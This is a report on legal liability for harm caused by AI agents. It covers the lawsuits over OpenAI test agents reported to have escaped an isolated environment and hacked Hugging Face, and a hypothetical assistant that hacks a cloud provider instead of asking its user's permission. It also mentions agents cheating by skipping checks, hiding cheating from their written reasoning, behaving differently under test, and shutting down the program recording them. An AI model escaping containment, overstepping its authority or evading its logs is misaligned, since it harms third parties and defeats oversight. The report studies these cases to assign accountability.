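The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the best-known test of these ideas. OpenAI was testing an experimental model's hacking abilities when agents running on the model escaped a supposedly isolated environment. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

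OpenAI had trained the model, built the test and run the agents, so there was no separate deployer or user to share the blame. The two lawsuits are therefore more about whether OpenAI was responsible at all than about how to divide the fault. Both are at an early stage, and their claims are allegations.

#### LASST's lawsuit

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, alleging that the company broke California's anti-hacking law. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that about 700 agents took part, seeking data that would help them score better in the tests. LASST also alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking. OpenAI calls the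 lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but the law may not fit its case well. AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the company the agents attacked is not a party to the suit. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's claimed injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the attack. OpenAI could argue that this injury is too remote from the hacking.

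The anti-hacking claim also requires "knowing" access, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Barring the autonomy defence does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST says employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

A Singapore case suggests how a court might look for that knowledge. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical fault led automated trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known of the mistake, the majority looked at what that side's programmer knew when writing the program. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the trades as a mistake. A court following the majority would ask what OpenAI's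 staff knew when they started the tests. But the trading programs followed fixed rules, and IMDA considers it an open question whether the same approach suits AI agents.

Bot Mutiny reports LASST's claim that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the attack began. If LASST proves this, it would be strong evidence that OpenAI was careless, because the company would have had a specific and recent warning. It would be weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents would attack another company.

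#### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and foreseeability is central to its case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous, but left out or removed safeguards that it puts in its public models and ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

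California is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost.

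California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. If staff saw the agents outside the test environment and carried on, OpenAI was aware of the risk, which would count heavily against it. If nobody noticed, the fault lies in poor monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

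#### The dispute over other incidents

Other incidents could help settle whether the attack was foreseeable. LASST points to an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and to others on Australian government websites. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says a coalition of 15 states also alleges unauthorised access to several networks before the Hugging Face breach. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refuses to give details of every incident. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

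The total means little without dates. The incidents that LASST lists came to light after July. An intrusion in May that OpenAI discovered in August would show that the danger existed in May, but not that OpenAI knew about it then. It could still support the allegation of poor monitoring if a competent system would have caught it. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's stronger claim, that OpenAI already knew its agents were running amok. To test that claim, a court would need to know when each incident happened, when OpenAI found out, and how serious it was, since an agent that opened a forbidden web page would be a much weaker warning than one that broke into a company.

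In its fullest public answer, which Smalley quotes, OpenAI says California seems to have picked on one company for a problem that all the large AI laboratories have found. It also says it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The first point could help OpenAI rebut the charge that it was unusually reckless. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, an industry's shared carelessness is not a defence. And if every major laboratory had found the problem before July, it would be harder to call an attack of this kind unforeseeable.

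Later defendants will find it even harder to argue that an agent's behaviour was unexpected. In November several advocacy groups sued five AI companies. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to Philadelphia's police and the bypassing of a paywall on Georgia's vote-count data. Such reports put other developers on notice, though they cannot prove what OpenAI should have known before July.

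Hugging Face could still bring its own claim for damages. OpenAI could then argue comparative fault, which AB 316 still allows, by saying that Hugging Face had been careless with its credentials. OpenAI would have a weak case for blaming Hugging Face for the previously unknown flaw, since a company can hardly fix a flaw that nobody has reported.

### When everyone took care

The IMDA paper uses a hypothetical to explore what happens when an agent causes harm even though everybody was careful. Company Y sells a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would. Alice uses it as a personal assistant. She lets it open a document, stored by cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and credit card details. With every task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

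Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Because Z's service is down for maintenance, the agent cannot open the document, so it hacks into Z's servers to get it. The hack keeps Z offline for longer and makes other customers' documents public. Identity thieves use some of the leaked data to steal money. In its written reasoning, the agent labels the hack a high-impact action that would normally require Alice's permission. But she is asleep, and the class might fill up before she wakes.

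Alice is hard to blame, because the group would judge her as a "reasonable non-technical user" and she gave the agent a sensible instruction. Watching it all night would defeat the purpose of having it. The browser tool's supplier provided a product that worked correctly, and Z took industry-standard security measures. The model developer and Company Y should have tested whether the agent followed instructions and avoided illegal acts, but they might have done so and still missed this behaviour. Company Y had warned Alice that the agent might act unexpectedly, but the warning did not help Z's other customers.

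The group also questioned whether the loss was foreseeable, since hacking seemed an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" for a personal assistant. That was in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company selling such an assistant now would find it harder to argue that the loss was unforeseeable. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and Company Y sells a product for booking restaurants and classes.

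Company Y may also be more at fault than it first appears. Alice's rule about asking permission was only text, which the model could fail to follow. Company Y could have built the scaffolding to end the task when the agent could not open the document. If that was feasible at a reasonable cost, leaving it out may have been careless. But some accidents will happen without anyone being at fault, because no set of limits covers every situation and an assistant that stops at every obstacle is not useful.

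### Who should bear the remaining loss?

Suppose Company Y has a million customers. Even with every reasonable precaution, its agents cause 40 accidents a year, each costing a stranger $50,000. That is $2 million a year, or $2 per customer. The table compares three ways to deal with this cost.

| Rule | Who bears the $2 million | What a victim has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The 40 victims | That somebody was careless, which is impossible here |
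| Strict liability for harm by the agent | Company Y, and its customers through higher prices | That Company Y's agent caused the loss |
| No-fault compensation | Whoever pays into the fund | That the fund covers this kind of loss |

#### Negligence

Under negligence law, a company that takes proper care pays nothing, so it has a reason to be careful and can try new products without unlimited risk. Negligence law also needs no new legislation. Most of the IMDA group thought existing law could deal with many agent cases, though it might need some adaptation.

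One objection to negligence is that strangers bear losses from a service that benefits Alice and Company Y. Negligence also does little to discourage agents whose total cost, including harm to strangers, exceeds their value. If customers valued this agent at $1 a year more than it cost to provide, Company Y could still profit from selling it while strangers bore $2 of losses per customer.

#### Strict liability

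Strict liability would add those losses to the price. It would also give Company Y a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, because every accident it prevented would save it money. Victims would not have to find out whether training, design or instructions caused the hack. The IMDA group considered making several companies liable to the victim, with one paying first and recovering contributions from the others.

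Some members worried that open-ended liability would keep companies out of the market, since one agent can harm many people in unpredictable ways. Others feared that users would become careless if they never had to pay, or that strict liability would treat careful developers the same as careless ones. The last fear is overstated, because if better testing halved Company Y's accidents, it would also halve the damages it paid.

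The group suggested limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping compensation, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. The last limit could work badly in Alice's case, because a one-step rule might compensate Z but not the customers whose data leaked, who had even less chance to prevent the harm.

Ordinary product liability may not be enough, because an agent can cause harm without being defective. A rule covering such harm would have to resemble the one in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The landowner was liable without being at fault because he had brought something onto his land that was dangerous if it escaped. Some of the IMDA group found this a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, but others did not want to class agents as dangerous things.

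The American version covers activities that are not in common use and remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. A booking assistant with a million customers probably wouldn't qualify, because it is in common use. Testing hundreds of hacking agents with their safeguards removed, as California alleges OpenAI did, would more plausibly qualify.

#### No-fault compensation

A no-fault scheme pays victims from a fund without deciding who was to blame. New Zealand has covered accidental injuries this way since 1974 and mostly bars lawsuits for compensation. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. A fund for AI agents could pay victims quickly and cover people harmed by an attacker's agent that nobody can trace.

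Both existing schemes compensate bodily injury, which doctors can usually verify. A fund for lost data or missed sales would have more trouble detecting inflated claims. If every company paid the same levy per customer, a company whose agents caused 40 accidents would pay the same as a similar company whose agents caused four. The fund could charge companies with more accidents a higher levy, as insurers do for workplace injuries, and recover its payments from any company that was at fault.

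The case for strict liability to strangers, such as Z's customers, is strongest when they can identify the company behind the agent and that company can insure against the loss. The case is weaker for a user's own losses, because the user chose the agent and benefits from it. A fund would be most useful when the company is bankrupt or nobody can identify it.

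## How can anyone prove which factor was at work?

Under the negligence and product liability rules that mostly apply today, a victim has to connect the harm to a particular failing. A log may show that an agent deleted the wrong records, but not whether it would have done the same with different training, a safer design, narrower access or a clearer instruction. The most direct way to find out is to change one of those conditions and run the task again.

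### What the records can show

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the groups of causes it can reveal. The agent's actions, its written reasoning and details such as timestamps can be relevant to all three groups. Tool records are relevant only to contextual factors, and change records only to system factors. A victim who has the tool records but not the developer's change records can therefore build a fuller case against the deployer than against the developer.

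| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction log | What the user asked, what the agent read and what it did, in order | Why the agent chose an action | Product developer or deployer |
| System prompt | The standing instructions in force at the time | Whether other wording would have prevented the harm | Whoever wrote it |
| Model version and settings | Which model to rerun, and how | What in its training produced the behaviour | Model developer |
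| Tool permissions | What the agent could reach, and whether it needed approval | Whether anyone knew the access was so broad | Deployer or tool supplier |
| Change records | What somebody altered shortly before the failure | Whether the alteration caused it | Developer or deployer |
| Written reasoning | Assumptions and plans the agent wrote down | Whether they really drove the action | Model developer, which may show others only a summary |

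Some evidence, such as browser settings and installed software, exists only on the user's or deployer's computers. Permissions are easy to change, and people tend to change them straight after an accident, so a deployer should save a copy of the evidence before repairing anything.

### Rerunning a failure

Suppose the office manager's request to clean up the customer database leaves the log below. All the figures in this example are invented.

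| Entry | Time | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00:02 | The manager asks the agent to "clean up the duplicate customers" |
| 2 | 9:00:09 | The agent searches for customers who share a name and finds 212 pairs |
| 3 | 9:00:15 | The agent tries to open the company's rules for matching customers, but its login does not allow it |
| 4 | 9:00:21 | The agent writes a plan to treat customers with the same name as duplicates |
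| 5 | 9:00:24 | The agent deletes 212 records, and the scaffolding does not ask for approval |
| 6 | 9:01:10 | The agent reports that the duplicates are gone |

The deleted records include 31 customers who were not duplicates. The agent deleted them at entry 5, but it may have decided to do so earlier. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes a way to check. An expert restores everything to its state before a given step, has the agent decide again many times, and looks for the latest step at which a new decision could still have prevented the harm.

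When the expert restarts the task before entry 5, the agent deletes genuine customers in all 100 reruns, because it follows the plan it has already written. When the expert restarts before entry 4, the agent deletes them in only 60 of 100 reruns, so the plan was the turning point. Restarting before entry 2 would also give about 60, because the agent would face the decision in entry 4 again, so this result would not show that the search was a mistake. Shah tested the method on small simulated processes with known causes, which are much simpler than a real office.

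The expert next changes one condition at a time and runs the whole task 100 times on a copy of the original database.

| What the expert changes | Who controls it | Runs that delete genuine customers |
|---|---|---:|
| Nothing | – | 60 |
| The request says "same name and same address" | User | 8 |
| The agent can open the matching rules | Deployer | 12 |
| The system prompt tells the agent to stop if it cannot find the rules | Product developer | 5 |
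| The agent's login can flag records but not delete them | Deployer | 0 |
| The previous version of the model replaces the current one | Model developer | 55 |

A more specific request would have prevented 52 of the 60 harmful runs, or 87%, which is well above the 50% that a civil court requires. But three other changes would also have prevented most of them. The reruns show that the harm had several causes, but they don't show which party should have acted differently. They also give no good reason to blame the model update, because its 5-point gap is well within the margin of error of about 14 points.

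To test whether a factor caused a failure, an expert also needs to rerun the task with nothing changed, for comparison. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted failed tasks in a simulated online shop from a randomly chosen step, repeating the agent's own action at that step. The agent went on to succeed in 27.7% of these reruns. An expert who added a warning to the prompt and saw 30% of reruns succeed could easily credit the warning with successes that would probably have happened without it.

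Reruns also cannot replay people, so they cannot show whether the manager would have noticed the mistake at an approval step.

### Why a rerun can mislead

A model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always pick the most likely word. Tiny rounding differences can grow into different chains of reasoning. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the hardware and the number of requests processed together shifted one model's accuracy by up to 9%.

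A few reruns therefore prove little. If the true rate of harm is 60%, five reruns will show two or fewer harmful deletions about a third of the time. A failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks will probably not appear in 100 reruns, so reruns without the failure do not clear anyone. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for recording what agents do and calls for investigators to report such a result as a failed search, "never exoneration".

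The restored copy may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no AI model added variation. The restored copies of a state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers included it, every copy matched the original. The task's final result never changed, so the error would have mattered more to an expert studying a particular step than to one counting harmful outcomes.

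Later tests may also differ from the original incident because the systems involved have changed. A developer may have retired the model, and testing its successor means testing a different product. Other companies' systems change too. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, so the command that wiped PocketOS's database would no longer do so at once. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so an agent might be more careful with an expert's copy of the database than it was with the real one.

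### Letting AI find the mistake

Reruns take time and need a working copy of everything the agent touched, so researchers have tried having an AI model read the log and identify the mistake.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first large test of tracing failures to their cause. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems of AI agents working together. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest step at which a correction would have led to success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

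The best method for identifying the agent at fault gave the model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. Showing the model one step at a time worked best for identifying the faulty step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Even a correct answer would have limited value in court, because each "agent" is one program in a team that a single company may have built.

Results had improved considerably by 2026. *FALAT* (2026) identified the right agent in 68% of failures by automatically assembled teams and 73% of failures by a hand-built one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identified the exact step in 47.6% and 34.5% of failures, respectively. Its method addresses the common error of blaming the most visible symptom. If an agent clicks the wrong link and then spends many steps trying to recover, those later steps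 look worse than the click. The method therefore shifts some of the suspicion back to the earlier steps they depended on.

Finding an agent's first mistake is still difficult in longer tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science. The strongest of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A small model the researchers trained to do this did better. But in about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually and had no single turning point.

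High scores on such tests can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In the paper's own collection, most failing agents had given up, and the labels put the mistake at that point by convention. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found another shortcut in runs where researchers had inserted errors. The agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, so models trained on those runs scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points.

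US federal judges consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. A program that picks the wrong step more than half the time would be poor proof, but an expert could use it to choose which steps to rerun. Canale and Soulis's results support that use. They let 13 models each replace one action in 62 failed tasks, and the best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over unchanged reruns. Single diagnoses were less dependable, since one model asked twice about the same failures chose the same step only 74% of the time.

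A correction can also succeed without identifying the original mistake. In one of these tasks, an agent issued refunds to a customer but sent an inadequate email. Rewriting the email usually fixed the result, but looking up an order nine steps earlier also fixed it in three of five reruns.

### The agent's own explanation

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can be useful evidence. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat on a test by skipping checks. In the invented log, the false assumption appears explicitly in entry 4.

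But the written reasoning is text the model generated, not a record of the computation behind the action, so it can leave out something that influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones.

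Few readers would suspect some of the things that influence a model's behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which models saw the same wrong claim either as their own earlier thought or as a message from a user or tool. Changing only the label raised the rate at which the models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Training can make an agent's logged reasoning even less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. An agent trained this way might still cheat without leaving any sign of it in the logs.

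Automatic analysis has the same problem because it relies on the same text. Xu and Gao tested three AI models that found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs. Without the agent's written reasoning, the models' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. It is better to use the reasoning as a source of theories to test. If the agent wrote that it could not open the matching rules, the expert can give it access and see whether the deletions stop.

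### Getting the records

In US federal courts, each side can demand relevant records from the other and subpoena them from outsiders, as long as the burden is proportionate to the case. A $100,000 loss might justify handing over the log, the system prompt and a list of recent changes, but it would hardly justify searching a leading model's training data.

Trade secrets seldom block disclosure completely. A judge can restrict the material to outside lawyers and experts, who might inspect the code on an isolated computer. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators of severe incidents could similarly examine the original model on the developer's premises.

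Agent logs can contain private emails, health details and passwords belonging to people with no part in the dispute. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but only after removing details that identified the users. An agent's log is harder to anonymize because those details may be evidence, for example if the agent confused two customers.

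By the time a victim asks for the log, it may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. Short retention protects privacy, but a company that discovers only at the end of the quarter that customers are missing may be too late to get the log. A victim should therefore write immediately to every company involved and ask it to preserve its records.

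### Lost and selective logs

Courts have long drawn conclusions, called adverse inferences, against people who withhold evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. A court could similarly assume that a missing log supported the victim's account.

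Modern US federal rules are less generous when electronic records are lost. A company must take reasonable steps to preserve them once it expects a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses them, the judge can order measures to offset the disadvantage to the other side, such as letting that side present evidence about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to the company only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of the information. Routine deletion before anyone expected a dispute normally has neither consequence.

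A company's log can also be accurate but incomplete. Cryptographic seals can reveal that somebody altered an entry, but not that the system never recorded an event. Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering the entries in each channel, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. They would also put the recorder out of the agent's reach. The precaution is reasonable, since Rahman and colleagues found a run in which the agent shut down the program recording its session.

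They also want a deployer to publish, before the agent starts work, a signed list of what it will record and for how long. A court could then tell whether a missing log had never existed or had disappeared. If the deployer promised a year of approval records but could produce only a month of them, it would have to explain the gap.

### When nobody can tell which defendant did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. California's supreme court required each hunter to prove that his shot was not the cause. Neither could, so both were liable. This rule is called alternative liability.

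The rule in *Summers* would suit a case in which two contractors each carelessly gave an agent power to delete a client's files, and one of the agents deleted them under a shared login. The client could prove that both contractors were careless but not whose agent deleted the files. The rule fits less well when the victim cannot tell whether a deletion came from the model's training or from the manager's vague request. It helps only against defendants whose carelessness the victim has already proved, and in such a case it is often unclear whether the developer was careless at all.

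*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) may offer more help. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell who in the operating room had caused it. The same court required the doctors and nurses to explain what had happened. It relied on the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. A stranger whose data an agent destroys is in a similar position, because they know nothing about what the companies did. But agents sometimes fail even when everybody has been careful, so a court may hesitate to infer carelessness from the accident alone. European law goes further by imposing disclosure duties and presumptions, which the section on new laws covers.

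### The easiest and hardest faults to prove

The user's instructions are usually the easiest source of fault to prove. They appear word for word at the top of the log, and an expert can rewrite them and rerun the task in an afternoon. Deployment is the next easiest, because permissions and approval settings are definite facts if someone saved a record of them. A missing safeguard in the design may be visible to anyone who buys the product, but proving how the scaffolding handled one command usually requires the developer's records. Training data is the hardest, because even a developer with full records may struggle to trace one action to the data that caused it.

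Uneven evidence can distort the division of fault. A jury may hear the manager's request read aloud and learn that better wording would have prevented 87% of the harmful runs, but hear nothing definite about how the developer trained the model. It may then assign the manager a large share simply because the evidence against the manager is clear. A deployer that keeps detailed logs faces the same risk, because it gives a jury more to criticise than a company that routinely deletes its logs.

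Experts can correct some of this tilt without seeing the training data. They could collect 20 versions of the request from ordinary office workers and run each many times. If the agent deleted genuine customers under most of them, the manager's wording would look normal and the product inadequate. They could also run another company's model in the same scaffolding. If harmful runs fell from 60 in 100 to 3, that would be strong evidence that the original model contributed, even if nobody found out which part of its training was to blame.

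## How can several factors be weighed against each other?

Reruns can show that several conditions each helped to cause a loss, but a jury still has to assign percentages to them. The usual legal test for causation cannot rank the causes, because it only gives a yes or no answer to whether the harm would have happened without a given condition.

A small invented case shows the problem. An agent wipes data worth $120,000 that a business was storing for a client. Three things contributed:

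- **Credential.** The deployer had left a live credential where the agent could find it.
- **Defect.** Flawed training data, which the developer had chosen, made the agent inclined to delete storage when it met an error.
- **Instruction.** The user, a freelance programmer, told the agent to "sort out the errors" without saying what it should leave alone.

The agent could not have reached the data without the credential. Once it had the credential, either the defect or the vague instruction would have been enough to cause the loss.

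### Why "without this, no harm" does not rank causes

Only the credential passes the usual but-for test, because either the defect or the vague instruction could have led to the harm without the other. As with the five data poisoners, a court could relax the test so that the developer and the user do not both escape liability, but that would not settle how much of the fault each should bear.

The test would be no more helpful if the loss had required all three conditions. Each condition would pass, so each party would count as a cause of the whole $120,000 loss. A jury would know that everyone contributed but not how much.

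### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide among the members of a group what they produce together. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) applies this method to damage caused by several wrongdoers, and *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) explains it for lawyers. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) applies it to price-fixing.

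The calculation starts with the loss that each possible group of factors would have caused by itself. In the invented case, the credential together with either the defect or the instruction would have caused the whole loss. No single factor would have caused any loss, nor would the defect and the instruction together. The next step is to add the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and note which addition causes the loss.

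| Order of adding the factors | Addition that brings about the loss |
|---|---|
| Credential, defect, instruction | Defect |
| Credential, instruction, defect | Instruction |
| Defect, credential, instruction | Credential |
| Defect, instruction, credential | Credential |
| Instruction, credential, defect | Credential |
| Instruction, defect, credential | Credential |

The credential brings about the loss in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, or $80,000. The defect and the instruction each get 1/6, or $20,000. Using all six orders, regardless of what happened first in the real incident, ensures that no factor gains or loses from its place in the list.

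For larger cases there is a general formula. With *n* factors, the share of factor *i* is the sum, over every group *S* that includes *i*, of

[(*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

Here *s* is the number of factors in the group and *v* is the damage the group would have caused. The credential makes the difference in two pairs, each with a weight of 1/6, and in the full group of three, which has a weight of 1/3. These weights again add up to 2/3.

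The main argument for the formula is that it is the only one with these three properties: the shares add up to the whole loss, factors that contribute equally get equal shares, and a factor's share depends only on what that factor adds to each group.

Real agents are less predictable than the one in this example, but an expert could rerun the agent and put how often the harm occurs into the same formula. Suppose that when the credential is exposed, the agent wipes the data in 60% of runs with the defect alone, 30% with the vague instruction alone and 80% with both. In all other cases, it never wipes the data. The defect then gets one-sixth of the 60 points it adds when only the credential is present, plus one-third of the 50 points it adds when both other factors are present. That is about 27 of the 80 points, or 33%. The credential gets 52% and the instruction 15%. Testing every combination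 of three factors takes up to eight sets of runs, while ten factors would take up to 1,024.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one factor. Suppose the training data had two defects, either of which would have been enough. If the expert lists them separately, the credential's share rises from 67% to 75% and the instruction's falls from 17% to 8%. The developer's total stays at 17% despite its extra mistake. Listing each party once avoids this, but then the shares depend on whether the model and the product came from one company or two.

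### The degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed measuring how close a factor came to being decisive. They defined a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. A factor that was not a cause gets zero.

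Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

In the invented case, the loss already depends on the credential, so *k* is 0 and the credential's degree is 1. The loss would depend on the defect after one change, making the instruction precise, so *k* is 1 and the defect's degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the instruction a degree of 1/2.

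These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares. Dividing each by 2 would give the credential 50% and the others 25% each. The deployer would then owe $60,000, compared with $80,000 under the Shapley value. No experiment can show which figure is right, because the two formulas measure different things. The Shapley value is easier to defend for dividing money, since its shares add up to the loss by design.

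Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the law often treats responsibility differently, citing the principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because another also caused the injury. By their measure, if ten failings had each been enough, together with the credential, to cause the harm, each would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/10, so a company could appear less responsible because its partners were careless too.

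The measure can also miss real differences. A voter in a 100–99 election has the same degree of responsibility as the only voter in a 1–0 election. The paper suggests giving factors different weights. If a defect weighed three times as much as the instruction, the defect would have a degree of 3/4 and the instruction 1/4. But the formula does not supply the weights. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since people tend to treat unusual events as causes. A jury might reasonably regard vague instructions as normal but exposed credentials as unusual.

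### When part of the loss has its own cause

Sometimes one party causes an initial loss and another makes it worse. Ferey and Dehez illustrate this with the English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). A bank employee whose leg was weak from childhood polio fell because the bank had not maintained its forecourt. A hospital then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated.

The Court of Appeal valued the fall at £53,945 and the amputation at a further £112,008. The bank had to bear the whole cost of the fall, because the hospital had no part in it. The judges calculated the two losses separately, but they used their own judgment to divide responsibility for the amputation. They held the bank 25% responsible, since the fall had brought the claimant to the hospital, and the hospital trust 75%. The bank's total was therefore £81,947 and the trust's £84,006.

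The Restatement recommends separating the parts of a loss that have different causes, then dividing each part according to responsibility. A court could take this approach if an AI agent deleted one day's bookings and a hosting company then lost a year's worth while trying to restore them.

Ferey and Dehez also argue that nobody should pay more than the damage they added. This rule is sensible in *Webb* but works badly in the invented case. Neither the defect nor the instruction added anything, because each would have caused the loss without the other, so the deployer would have to pay the full $120,000. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire added anything, so no division satisfies the rule. The Shapley value still gives a usable answer there, assigning half to each fire.

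### The Hand formula

The calculations so far treat an honest slip and a reckless choice alike. The Learned Hand test, from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), can separate careless parties from careful ones. In that case, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank, and its owner had to bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended. According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998), the opinion was the first to use explicit cost-benefit analysis in assigning tort liability.

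Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. The table applies this formula to the $120,000 loss using invented figures, with P as the amount by which each precaution lowers the probability of the accident. It assumes that the developer has 10,000 customers, most of whom have not exposed a credential.

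| Party and precaution | B | P | PL | Careless? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Deployer moves the credential | $200 | 2% | $2,400 | Yes |
| Developer corrects the training data | $50 per customer | 0.1% | $120 per customer | Yes |
| User spends two minutes writing a precise instruction | $1.67 | 0.001% | $1.20 | No |

A change in what somebody knew can reverse the result. If the user had seen the live credential in the folder, they might have estimated the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000. PL would then be $120, and two minutes of writing would clearly be worthwhile. The cost of a precaution matters as much. If correcting the data cost $2 million, or $200 per customer, the developer would not be careless for leaving the defect in place, even though it contributed to the loss.

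Chockler and Halpern account for what a party knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before it acted, weighted by their probability. For example, suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet is fully responsible for the death, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

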